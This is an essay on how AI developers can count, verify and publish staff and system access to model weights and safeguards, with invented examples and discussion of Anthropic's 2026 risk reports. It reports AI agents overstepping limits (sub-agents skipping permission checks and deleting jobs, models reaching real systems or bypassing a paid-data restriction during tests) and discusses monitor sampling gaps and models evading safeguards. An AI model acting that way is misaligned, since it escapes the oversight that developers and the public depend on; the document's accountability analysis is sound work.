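A company will sometimes have good reason to change what it counts. For example, it may decide that counting sessions overstates its emergencies and that it should report incidents instead. If it simply switches, readers can't tell whether a change in the figures reflects the new definition or a change in conduct. The FBI's search figures had the same problem.

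The solution is to continue the old series alongside the new one. In this invented example, a company adopts the new definition in the third quarter:

| Quarter | Old definition: sessions | New definition: incidents |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | |
| 2 | 44 | |
| 3 | 52 | 15 |
| 4 | 57 | 16 |

If the company published only the figure under the definition in force at the time, readers would see 44 followed by 15 and might think that emergencies had fallen by two-thirds, although the old series shows a rise of 18%. A year of overlap is a sensible minimum, because some work is seasonal. If the company still has the old logs, it should also recalculate earlier quarters under the new definition.

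### Set the thresholds in advance

Someone has to decide when a figure is bad enough to investigate. If the company's executives make that decision after they see the figure, they can always find a reason why this quarter was special. The company should therefore publish a list of thresholds before the first report and agree that crossing any of them starts an inquiry by a named outsider with access to the logs. For the company in the model report, the list might be:

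1. Eight or more break-glass incidents in a quarter, if the past average is four
2. Independent review of less than 80% of break-glass sessions and overrides
3. A rise of more than a quarter in the number of people with standing access over a year
4. Any confirmed misuse, or any override by an executive that nobody independent has reviewed within 14 days
5. A late report, or a change of definition without the old series

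This company crossed the second threshold in July–September because the independent share was 77%. Its six break-glass incidents were under the limit, so the inquiry would begin with the reviews rather than those incidents.

A threshold of eight is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases. If incidents occur independently at an average of four a quarter, eight or more will occur by chance in about 5% of quarters, or roughly once every five years. If the true average doubles to eight, the count has a 55% chance of reaching the threshold in any one quarter and about an 80% chance of reaching it at least once in two. Raising the threshold to ten would reduce false alarms to about one in 30 years, but the chance of detecting the doubling in a given quarter would fall to 28%. An unnecessary inquiry takes some staff time and causes embarrassment, but missing a real increase could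 do much more harm when the access is to model weights, so the lower threshold seems better.

Rare and serious events need no statistics. One confirmed theft of weights justifies an inquiry whatever the average was.

Gomez and colleagues list rapid, ad hoc reviews as an option for an internal audit team, which could start work the same day. But the team reports to the company's own board, so it shouldn't replace the outsider when the event involves an executive. The chief executive might still refuse to let the outsider in. If the thresholds are public, readers will at least know from the figures that an inquiry was due, provided the figures are accurate.

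A company can also stay just below the quarterly limit of eight. Seven incidents every quarter add up to 28 a year, against a past average of 16. A second limit of 24 over any four consecutive quarters would catch this. The company should keep the average of four fixed unless an outsider agrees to change it. If it recalculated the average every year, a slow rise in emergencies would raise the threshold too, and might never cross it.

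## Finding access that was never logged

Thresholds work only on events that are counted. The best-documented case of a large gap in an AI developer's records comes from the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026 the filters did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

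The cause was a flag, a software setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught, so nothing reached a reviewer. Raw transcripts of the conversations survived.

Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even an attacker with few resources. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer, who tries to get harmful answers out of a model so that the company can fix the weakness.

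Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains how Anthropic found the gap. An outside tip in April alerted the company to contractors misusing a key on the same platforms, but The Next Web describes that as a separate failure.

Anthropic then had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

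| Origin of the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

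That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary contractors if Sonnet 5 recognised the dangerous conversations. It is weaker for red-teamers, because finding no misuse in a sample of 30 is compatible with misuse in up to about a tenth of their flagged transcripts. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading the 757 flagged transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, which are the most relevant to insiders.

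### What a count would have shown

A count of overrides for those eleven months would have been close to zero, because the platforms had no blocks to override. At most, a very careful company might have recorded one event, when someone applied the flag to the platforms.

A count of people with exemptions could have missed the problem too. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one of the company's protections. At the time, the 50,000 people on the feedback platforms were exempt in practice, but Anthropic had not vetted them. A count based on its vetting records would have left them all out.

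The number of blocks might have revealed the gap, but only if each platform had its own figure, because a company-wide total would have hidden a platform with no blocks. Sonnet 5 later flagged more than a thousand transcripts, so a working filter would almost certainly have blocked something in 133 million exchanges, and a count of zero for that platform should have prompted someone to ask why.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help people produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It has since raised its rating of the February risk to low, and acknowledges that its earlier assessment did not consider the feedback platforms. It also believes the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

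Voluntary disclosure corrected a public safety rating, explained how the safeguard had failed, and gave other developers a specific fault to look for, which Anthropic says was part of its purpose. A bare count would have done none of this. thezvi, who was at first sceptical of these reports, now praises Anthropic for revealing failures it had no obligation to reveal. But the public learned of the gap four months after it closed, and Anthropic entirely redacted another incident from the same report. The Next Web says no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether other companies have checked.

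Outside review of such a report does not solve the problem either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can test a company's reasoning, but they cannot find an event that the company missed.

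### Gaps that came to light by accident

Anthropic's monitoring also missed cases of its models reaching the open internet during tests of their hacking ability. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest incident, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the search covered about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. Anthropic later acknowledged that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts, and only afterwards.

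In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion was how anyone found out, as noted on ai.rud.is. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agents had only read files, the company might never have noticed them.

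A company that waits for a rival's disclosure or a broken cluster will find only some of the gaps in its logs. IAPS recommends tamper-proof logging, which is worth having, but it protects only entries that were made. Cryptographic proofs about a log have the same limit. A company needs evidence from outside the log to find events that are missing from it.

### Comparing separate records

Most privileged access leaves traces in several systems. One system holds the approvals, another checks the cryptographic keys that unlock the weights, and a third measures computing time so that the company can pay for it. An investigator can search the access log for a session that matches each entry in these records, a process called reconciliation. The Justice Department's inspectors did much the same with the FBI's letters in 2007.

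The figures below are invented and cover one month:

| Record the investigator starts from | Total | Matched in the access log | Unmatched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approvals for temporary access | 200 | 188 | 12 |
| Uses of the key to the weights | 310 | 303 | 7 |
| Computing hours on helpful-only models | 9,400 | 9,150 | 250 |

The 12 unmatched approvals may be harmless, since people sometimes get permission and then don't need it. The seven unmatched key uses are more serious, because someone unlocked the weights and the log contains no matching session. The 250 hours could be one long job or hundreds of short ones, so the investigator has to trace them before anyone can say how many events are missing.

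Overrides are harder to find this way, since someone can order one aloud without using a key. But a block should have a visible effect. If a monitor halts a training run, the run should stop using computing time until someone fixes the fault or records an override. If the run continues and there is no override in the log, someone has to explain why.

The comparison is useful only if the records are separate. If one system copies its entries from another, the two will agree even when both are wrong. Anthropic's flag had a similar effect, because a single setting turned off both the filter and the record of what it would have caught. But the computers serving the contractors must still have been doing work. Routinely comparing the number of exchanges with the number the classifiers had checked would have shown millions of exchanges and no checks, probably within weeks.

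Some mismatches will be false alarms, because two systems' clocks may differ by a few minutes or one approval may cover five sessions. The company should decide in advance how close two entries must be to count as a match, for the same reason it sets thresholds in advance. Someone who runs none of the systems should investigate the remaining mismatches.

### Inserting test events

A company can also test its logging by creating access events on purpose. An internal auditor might open a dummy file stored alongside the real weights, or run a helpful-only model on a harmless question. She keeps a private list of what she did and when, and at the end of the quarter she checks how many of those events are in the log.

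Suppose someone makes 50 test accesses and finds 47 of them in the log. The log recorded 94% of the tests, so if it also contains 141 real accesses, the true number of real accesses is probably about 141 / 0.94 = 150. With only 50 tests, the true recording rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%, which puts the number of real accesses between about 142 and 170.

The three missing tests may matter more than the percentage. If they were scattered across the company, the log may be losing a few entries at random. If they were the only three tests she made on one platform, that platform probably isn't recording anything. She should therefore report the results for each system separately. One harmless message designed to trigger the classifier on Anthropic's feedback platforms would have exposed the fault, because it would have produced neither a block nor a record.

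But a test plan based on the February assessment would have skipped the feedback platforms, because the assessment did. A safer starting point is a list of every system that uses a model or stores its weights, compiled from bills and network records instead of the security team's documents.

The auditor also needs to check what happens to each test after it is logged. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use has a second stage that filters out false alarms before people look at the results. In thezvi's account of the company's evaluations, this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also threw out most of the real problems. An event can therefore be logged, and even trigger an alert, without reaching a reviewer. If the company publishes a count, the auditor should finally check that the test would have appeared in the right category. The company should then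 subtract the tests from the total or list them separately, as it would with practice drills.

Ordinary tests measure how well the log records access by people who aren't trying to avoid it. A red team can also search for weaknesses. A METR staff member red-teamed Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to thezvi, none was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. That is only mildly reassuring, since Anthropic already knew of worse ones.

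### Estimating the total from two records

Two incomplete records can give an estimate of how many events are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish in one catch and see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Suppose that over a year a developer's access log contains 120 break-glass events and its outage reports mention 90. Matching them shows that 60 events are in both. The reasoning then goes as follows:

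1. Of the 90 events in the outage reports, 60 are also in the access log. The log caught two-thirds of them.
2. If the log is equally good at catching other events, it contains two-thirds of all events.
3. The log contains 120 events, so the total is 120 / (2/3) = 180.

The general formula is

*N* = (*A* × *B*) / *M*,

where *A* and *B* are the numbers of events in the two records, *M* is the number in both, and *N* is the estimated total. The two records together contain 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different events, so about 30 are in neither:

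| | In the outage reports | Not in the outage reports | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In the access log | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not in the access log | 30 | **30 (estimated)** | 60 |
| Total | 90 | 90 | 180 |

Because of chance alone, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 200, which means 10 to 50 missing events. Poor matching adds further error. If the investigator failed to recognise ten of the 60 pairs, the estimate would rise to 120 × 90 / 50 = 216.

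The method also assumes that an event's presence in one record doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. An insider who hides from both records breaks this assumption. If an administrator uses break-glass access another 40 times and keeps those uses out of both records, the true total rises to 220. The log still contains 120 events and the outage reports 90, with 60 in both, so the formula still gives 180. It would give the same estimate for any number of hidden uses.

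The estimate can be too low even if nobody hides anything. A company might have 100 events on new systems, where each record catches 90%, and 100 on old systems, where each catches 10%. Each record then contains 90 + 10 = 100 events, and if the records are independent within each group, they share 81 + 1 = 82. The estimate is 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122, but the true total is 200. Separate estimates for the new and old systems would each be 100, although the one for old systems would be very unreliable because it depends on a single shared event.

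The estimate will instead be too high if engineers write outage reports mainly when the access log is down, because few events will then appear in both records. At an AI developer, an estimate that is too low seems more likely, since a neglected system will tend to be missing from every record. The company should therefore treat the result as a rough minimum. An estimate of 180 is good evidence that a published count of 120 is too low, but it can't rule out that an insider has done something unseen.

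### Publishing what the count leaves out

None of these methods can prove that a count is complete. But a developer can state next to its counts which systems they cover and which they leave out. If the FBI had done this, its search figures might have come with a warning that nobody was counting uses of the filter.

Anthropic's August report comes close to giving a coverage statement for its monitoring of internal AI use. According to the blog ai.rud.is, one monitor reads 25% of the potentially consequential actions taken through common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and, inconsistently, 0.02% of everything else. People then look at about 50 cases a week. The blog adds that the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

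These rates affect how strongly a clean result suggests that no misuse occurred. If the monitor samples requests at random at a rate of 0.2%, it has a one in 500 chance of reading a single request, and about a 63% chance of reading at least one if someone makes 500. Even if it reads a request that is misuse, it may not recognise it.

thezvi notes that Anthropic leaves some non-coding use out of this monitoring but logs most of it. If a problem emerges later, staff can go back to logged traffic, as they did with the contractors' transcripts, but not to traffic that nobody recorded. A coverage statement should therefore give both the share of traffic that is read and the share that is recorded.

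For the imaginary developer whose quarterly figures appeared earlier, the statement might look like this:

| Kind of system | In the count? | Test events recorded | Unmatched entries |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Storage for model weights | Yes | 40 of 40 | 2 |
| Research clusters | Yes | 37 of 40 | 11 |
| Contractor platforms | Only since August | 6 of 10 | 25 |
| Older evaluation servers | No | 0 of 10 | Not compared |

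The company reported that no contractors had standing access, but this is weak evidence that none did, because the company counted access on the contractors' platforms for only part of the quarter and its log missed four of the ten tests there. The figures for access to the weights are much more trustworthy. The table names kinds of system instead of particular machines, which gives readers most of the information they need while revealing less that would help an attacker.

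The statement should also say when the company last checked its list of systems, and who checked it. A system the company has forgotten won't appear even under "No". Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for problems, including concerning behaviour by insiders. thezvi thinks Anthropic is not close to this yet. Until a developer reaches that state, it should present its counts as minimums.

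Better coverage will usually raise the count. If the company starts logging the older evaluation servers in October and records 15 break-glass sessions on them, it should show those 15 separately, as it would after changing a definition. It should also correct earlier reports where the evidence survives, as Anthropic did with its February rating, and enter "unknown" for quarters where no evidence survives.

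## Publishing without helping attackers

Stating what a count leaves out also helps attackers. In the invented example, the coverage table shows that nobody logs access to the older evaluation servers, so anyone who wanted to run a helpful-only model unobserved would know which machines to use.

### What an attacker could learn

A foreign intelligence service that wants a model's weights has to bribe, blackmail or hack someone who can open them. The model report shows that two executives have standing access. If the company's website lists eight executives, the service has a short list of targets.

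A thief can use published review times to estimate how long she has before anyone reviews her access. If reviews are due within 14 days, she may have two weeks to sell what she copied and leave the country. If the dates of emergencies are also published, an attacker could compare them with public outage notices to work out which failures lead staff to open emergency access, then cause such a failure and get in while normal approval is suspended.

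Even a report of zero incidents can help an attacker. If a spy copied the weights in May and reads in August that the company found no misuse, he learns that nobody has noticed him.

The attacker may also be an AI model. Charnock and colleagues warn that misaligned models could use details of a company's safeguards to evade them. Anthropic admits that its monitoring of internal AI use can be disabled in simple ways. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic left the details out of its public August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Anthropic also asked several of its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and thezvi notes that none mentioned these simple ways of disabling it. That is some evidence that the details are worth withholding, though a model that meant to use a weakness might not mention it.

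In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A developer whose defences met that standard could publish nearly everything about them. But Anthropic concedes in its report that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, so details of their defences are still useful to attackers.

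The case for secrecy is weaker when the threat comes from insiders. An engineer who works on the evaluation servers already knows that they keep no log. Leaving this out of the report hides it from foreign spies and the public, but not from the people the report is supposed to restrain.

### What to publish and what to withhold

The items in a report differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker:

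| Item | What an attacker gains | What the public loses if it is withheld | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people with standing access | A rough number of targets | A measure of how many people could steal the weights | Publish, merging very small groups |
| Their names | A list of people to bribe or hack | Very little | Withhold |
| Rules for granting access | Some help in faking a request | Any standard for judging an override | Publish the rules but not the technical settings |
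| Counts of break-glass events and overrides | Almost nothing | The trend | Publish |
| Exact time of an emergency | A pattern to exploit | Little, if the quarter is known | Publish the quarter only |
| Share of reviews done on time | An idea of how long she has to escape | Evidence that anyone is checking | Publish |
| Systems without logs | A place to act unseen | A way to judge how far to trust the count | Publish the number now and the kinds later |
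| How monitoring selects what to read | Ways to avoid it | Little, for most readers | Show to outside reviewers |
| Confirmed misuse | Knowledge of whether anyone has noticed | The most important fact in the report | Publish after a fixed delay |

Charnock and colleagues similarly distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations. Describing alignment practices will generally not expose a specific weakness, but describing safeguards could. For staff access, the equivalent distinction is between a rule and the mechanism that enforces it. Anthropic's August report discloses that two people must approve access to the weights and that privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. A thief could learn from this that she needs an accomplice, but not how to fool the software that checks for a second approval.

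The same report lists ten controls on the weights and redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers learn that most of the controls have caveats. An attacker who picks a control at random has a 60% chance of choosing one with a caveat, but still has to find out what the caveat is and whether it is exploitable.

The coverage statement needs similar care. The company could first publish that one of its four kinds of system is outside the count, without naming it. It would name the older evaluation servers once it had started logging them, or after 90 days, whichever came first. Without the deadline, a company could keep a gap secret by never fixing it.

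### Justifying secrecy in public

In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that a democracy's decision to keep something secret should itself be public. Citizens cannot hold officials to account for a policy they know nothing about, but some policies fail if everyone knows the details. Citizens or their representatives must therefore be able to debate whether a kind of secrecy is justified, even if they never see the particular facts. Unmarked police cars meet this test because voters can approve or forbid their use without knowing where the cars are.

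In "Deep Secrecy" (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen classifies secrets by how much outsiders know about them. A secret is shallow if the public knows that someone is withholding a particular piece of information. It is deep if a small group of similar officials also conceals that there is anything to know. Most secrets lie in between, depending on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

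Suppose a developer lets its chief executive run any model without approval. It could handle this exemption in three ways:

1. The published access rules include the exemption. There is no secret.
2. The published rules contain a section headed "Executive access", with the text withheld for security reasons. The secret is shallow.
3. The published rules state that everyone needs approval, and a private memo exempts the chief executive. The secret is deep.

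Under the second approach, a journalist can ask what the section contains and a legislator can demand to see it, but under the third, nobody outside knows to ask. The second approach can still fail Thompson's test if the reason for withholding the text is bad. The reason is probably bad here, because an attacker who read the exemption would gain little beyond another reason to target an account they would have targeted anyway.

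Anthropic's redaction rules do well against Pozen's standard. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in its public risk reports and aims to justify each one briefly. The policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redaction. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. The company also publishes a marked-up copy of each new version of the policy, so readers can see whether the redaction rules have loosened.

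The policy has weaknesses. Its list of grounds for redaction begins with "include but are not limited to", so it does not rule out redacting something because it is embarrassing. Some redactions also hide the subject of the removed text. For example, one entry on the contents page of Anthropic's February report reads only "7.7 [Appendix redacted]".

The policy requires an outside review if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A report is "significantly redacted" if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's own senior officers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, decide whether a report fits this description. Any other report requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one. According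 to The Next Web, the Trust had not asked for one when the August report came out.

Thompson's standard is harder for a private company to meet, because the public can read Anthropic's rules but has no vote on them. A legislature can give the public a say by setting rules in law. California's SB 53 lists the grounds on which a developer may redact the documents the law requires, including trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This rule would not cover a voluntary count of privileged access, but a developer could promise to follow it.

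A rule about redactions doesn't cover facts that were never in the draft. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, mentions no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. Yet it found that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. Counting redactions would have suggested that nothing was missing. For reports on privileged access, a fixed list of categories helps because readers will notice if one, such as executives, is dropped.

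### Delay

Much of the information that helps an attacker soon loses its value. For example, the date of an emergency no longer helps once the company has closed the emergency session and fixed the fault. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving some sensitive details to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

A delay is too long if readers can no longer do anything with the information. By then the person responsible may have left, or the company may have deleted the logs. A reasonable limit is about four months from any event to its appearance in a public report:

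- Routine counts come out 30 days after the end of each quarter, so an event on the first day waits about four months.
- Answers about grave events come out monthly, 90 days after the month ends. The longest wait is again about four months.

The fixed 90-day delay gives the company time to investigate a theft without revealing the investigation. If it published most answers at once and held back only the sensitive ones, the missing answers could warn the thief. Security researchers use a similar delay. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. If the police need longer, an outsider should have to approve the extension.

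Anthropic's risk reports can be slower. The policy calls for one every three to six months, covering events up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. An event just after that date could go unreported for seven months. The August report covered events up to 15 July and came out on 14 August. thezvi says that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems "like quite a while".

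Publishing quickly can also make a report incomplete. On 30 July 2026, a week after it began reviewing transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on a search by AI agents, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, three months before the one that a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes as the earliest. Anthropic published the correction on 9 September. Readers were still better off learning about three incidents in July and the fourth in September than learning nothing until September. A developer can likewise publish its counts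 early and mark the first figures as provisional.

### Bands

A company can also publish a range instead of an exact count. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 gives American companies four ways to report the national security demands they receive:

| Bands | What the company can report | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 0–999, 1,000–1,999 and so on | Several kinds of demand, each separately | Twice a year |
| 0–499, 500–999 and so on | Fewer kinds, each separately | Twice a year |
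| 0–249, 250–499 and so on | All demands together | Twice a year |
| 0–99, 100–199 and so on | All demands together | Once a year, at least a year late |

A company that wants to report in narrower bands must give less detail about the kinds of demand it receives, and for the narrowest bands it must also wait before publishing. Under the first two options, a company that receives its first surveillance order for a new product must leave the order out of its reports for 540 days, which stops targets from learning that the government has begun to watch the product. That delay would be far too long for an AI developer's overrides, since six quarterly reports would come out in that time.

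Twitter wanted to publish exact figures for the demands it had received in the second half of 2013, and in 2014 it sent the government a draft report. The FBI objected to parts of it, and Twitter sued. In March 2023, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in *Twitter v. Garland*. It held that the restriction met the strictest First Amendment test, because exact figures could show foreign adversaries how closely the government was watching the platform. The judges relied partly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

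The ruling concerns secret government demands, so it doesn't stop a developer from publishing how often its own staff use break-glass access. The court's reasoning also applies poorly to such a count. A surveillance target who learns that the government watches one service closely can move to another, but a thief gains almost nothing useful from learning that a company had six emergencies instead of two.

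Wide bands would make the model report misleading. With bands of 100, readers would miss two important changes, the rise in break-glass incidents from 2 to 6 and the rise in break-glass sessions from 9 to 31, because all four figures fall in 0–99. They would see grants of temporary access move up a band, even though the number barely changed, from 581 to 602.

Wide bands also make it harder for employees to expose a false report, because an engineer who could contradict a published count of three can't dispute a published range of "0–99".

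If a company must use bands for small counts, it should make them narrow and match them to its thresholds. Eight break-glass incidents would trigger an inquiry, so the bands for those incidents could be 0, 1–3, 4–7, and 8 or more. The model report would then show the count moving from 1–3 to 4–7.

### Random noise

Differential privacy is a method for publishing statistics about a set of records while hiding whether any one record is in it. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Suppose that two logs, *D* and *D′*, are identical except that one contains an extra event. A publishing method *M* is differentially private with privacy parameter *ε* if, for every such pair of logs and every set *S* of possible results,

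Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*].

A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. The extra event can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely when *ε* = 1, and at most about 1.1 times as likely when *ε* = 0.1.

For a count, the usual method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. One event changes a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/*ε*, which gives it a standard deviation of √2/*ε*. If the true number of overrides is 3, the results are:

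| | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4 | 14 |
| Range that contains 95% of published figures | 0 to 6 | −27 to 33 |
| Chance that the published figure is below zero | 2.5% | 37% |

The figure is still of some use with *ε* = 1 but nearly useless with *ε* = 0.1. At *ε* = 0.1, a company that replaced negative figures with zero would report zero overrides more than a third of the time.

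Differential privacy is especially unsuitable for reporting rare, serious events, because it is designed to hide whether any single event happened, which is what the public most needs to know in these cases. Suppose a reader believes there was at most one theft of the weights this quarter, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it happened. If the company publishes the number of thefts with noise added, even the most alarming figure can raise the reader's estimate only to about 2.7% if *ε* = 1, or 1.1% if *ε* = 0.1.

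One solution is to add noise only to routine counts and give exact answers about a short list of grave events. For each month, the company would answer yes or no to questions such as these:

1. Did anyone copy model weights to a place the company had not approved?
2. Did anyone change or delete access logs without permission?
3. Did an executive override a safeguard without an independent review within 14 days?
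4. Did anyone secretly alter a model's training or instructions?

A company that answers "no" can only mean that it found no such event. But employees can contradict an exact answer more easily than a vague one, and the company would find it harder to excuse a false exact answer as a mistake.

Routine counts may not need noise. Noise hides single events but leaves the general level visible, and an attacker is more likely to want the general level. If 32 people can open the weights, a published figure of 31 or 34 is just as useful to him. Noise also stops the report's figures from adding up, which removes one of the few checks a reader can make. And it gives a dishonest company an excuse for any discrepancy, unless the company can prove that it drew the noise fairly, perhaps with a zero-knowledge proof.

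Noise is better suited to protecting individuals, for example when a single sanction would let colleagues identify who received it. For most other lines, an exact count published after a short delay is simpler and more informative.

### The incident Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed one incident from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. The public knows this because of an unusual review. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, the model judged the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms, which Anthropic published.

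The third criticism was that the redacted incident was among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models. Mythos 5 wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail.

The model's opinion deserves some weight because it had access to internal records that outsiders lack. It also pointed out that it had a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. That conflict would more plausibly lead it to hide a damaging incident than to ask for its publication. But Anthropic trained the model, and a 24-minute review may have missed a good reason for secrecy, such as a promise to another company.

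This is a shallow secret by Pozen's standard, because outsiders know that the incident exists, roughly what it concerns and that a reviewer objected to its removal. It meets Thompson's standard less well, because nobody can debate whether the secrecy is justified without knowing which ground Anthropic relied on, and The Next Web reports none.

Anthropic has described sensitive incidents in general terms. The same report describes how an agent deleted jobs on a cluster with "very sensitive resources", without identifying the resources. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of misbehaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic left out the organisations'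 names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and privately notified the agencies and the White House.

An abstract version of the redacted incident could have covered five points:

- whether it happened in training, testing or internal use
- whether the model acted against instructions
- how long it took someone to notice, and whether monitoring or luck revealed it
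- whether it harmed anyone outside the company
- which ground for redaction applies to the rest

For some incidents, even this much is unsafe to publish. If the danger comes from a trick that anyone could copy, one sentence about how it worked may give it away. But the last three points would rarely reveal a trick, so sensitive details alone don't justify full redaction.

Anthropic may have redacted the incidents to avoid embarrassment, though this is less likely given that it volunteered several failures that looked bad elsewhere in the report. thezvi considers the report modestly good news provided the redacted incidents "don't change things much", but readers of the public version can't tell whether they do.

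## Proving that a published count matches the log

A reader who sees only a total can't tell whether the company added up its log correctly or whether someone deleted entries first. Publishing the whole log would let readers check both, but it would also help attackers. The company can instead publish short cryptographic fingerprints that commit it to the log's contents without revealing them, and later prove that its total agrees with those fingerprints.

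### Fingerprints and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string, called its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. Changing one letter of the record produces a completely different fingerprint, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find two records with the same fingerprint.

A fingerprint of a short record can still give the record away, because an outsider could guess "break-glass login, storage team, 3 April", hash the guess and see whether the fingerprints match. The company therefore adds a long random string to each record before hashing it, which produces a commitment. Outsiders learn nothing useful from the commitment, but the company can later open it by showing the record and the random string, which anyone can then hash again to check.

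A Merkle tree combines many fingerprints into one. The IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft internet standard, defines each parent in the tree as the hash of its two children combined.

Suppose a developer logs four events on 1 April. Real fingerprints are too long to work through by hand, so this example uses invented three-digit ones:

| Event | Fingerprint |
|---|---:|
| 1. Break-glass login during an outage | 412 |
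| 2. Run of a helpful-only model | 275 |
| 3. Override of a block on a training run | 638 |
| 4. Reading of model weights | 190 |

It also combines them with a toy rule: multiply the left number by 3 and the right by 7, add the results, and keep the last three digits.

- Events 1 and 2: 3 × 412 + 7 × 275 = 3,161, which gives 161.
- Events 3 and 4: 3 × 638 + 7 × 190 = 3,244, which gives 244.
- Both pairs: 3 × 161 + 7 × 244 = 2,191, which gives 191.

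```
              191
            /     \
         161       244
        /   \     /   \
      412   275 638   190
```

The number at the top, 191, is the root. The company publishes it and keeps everything else secret. If someone later alters event 3 so that its fingerprint becomes 639, the pair above it becomes 247 and the root becomes 212. Anyone who kept the old root will notice. (The toy rule is easy to cheat, because it has only a thousand possible results.)

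An engineer whose decision was overruled in event 3 can use an *inclusion proof* to check whether the override is in the log. She has the record, so she can work out its fingerprint, 638, herself. The company gives her two other fingerprints, 190 and 161. She combines 638 with 190 to get 244, then 161 with 244 to get 191, and compares 191 with the published root. She does this without seeing any other record. In a log of a million events, she would need only 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes.

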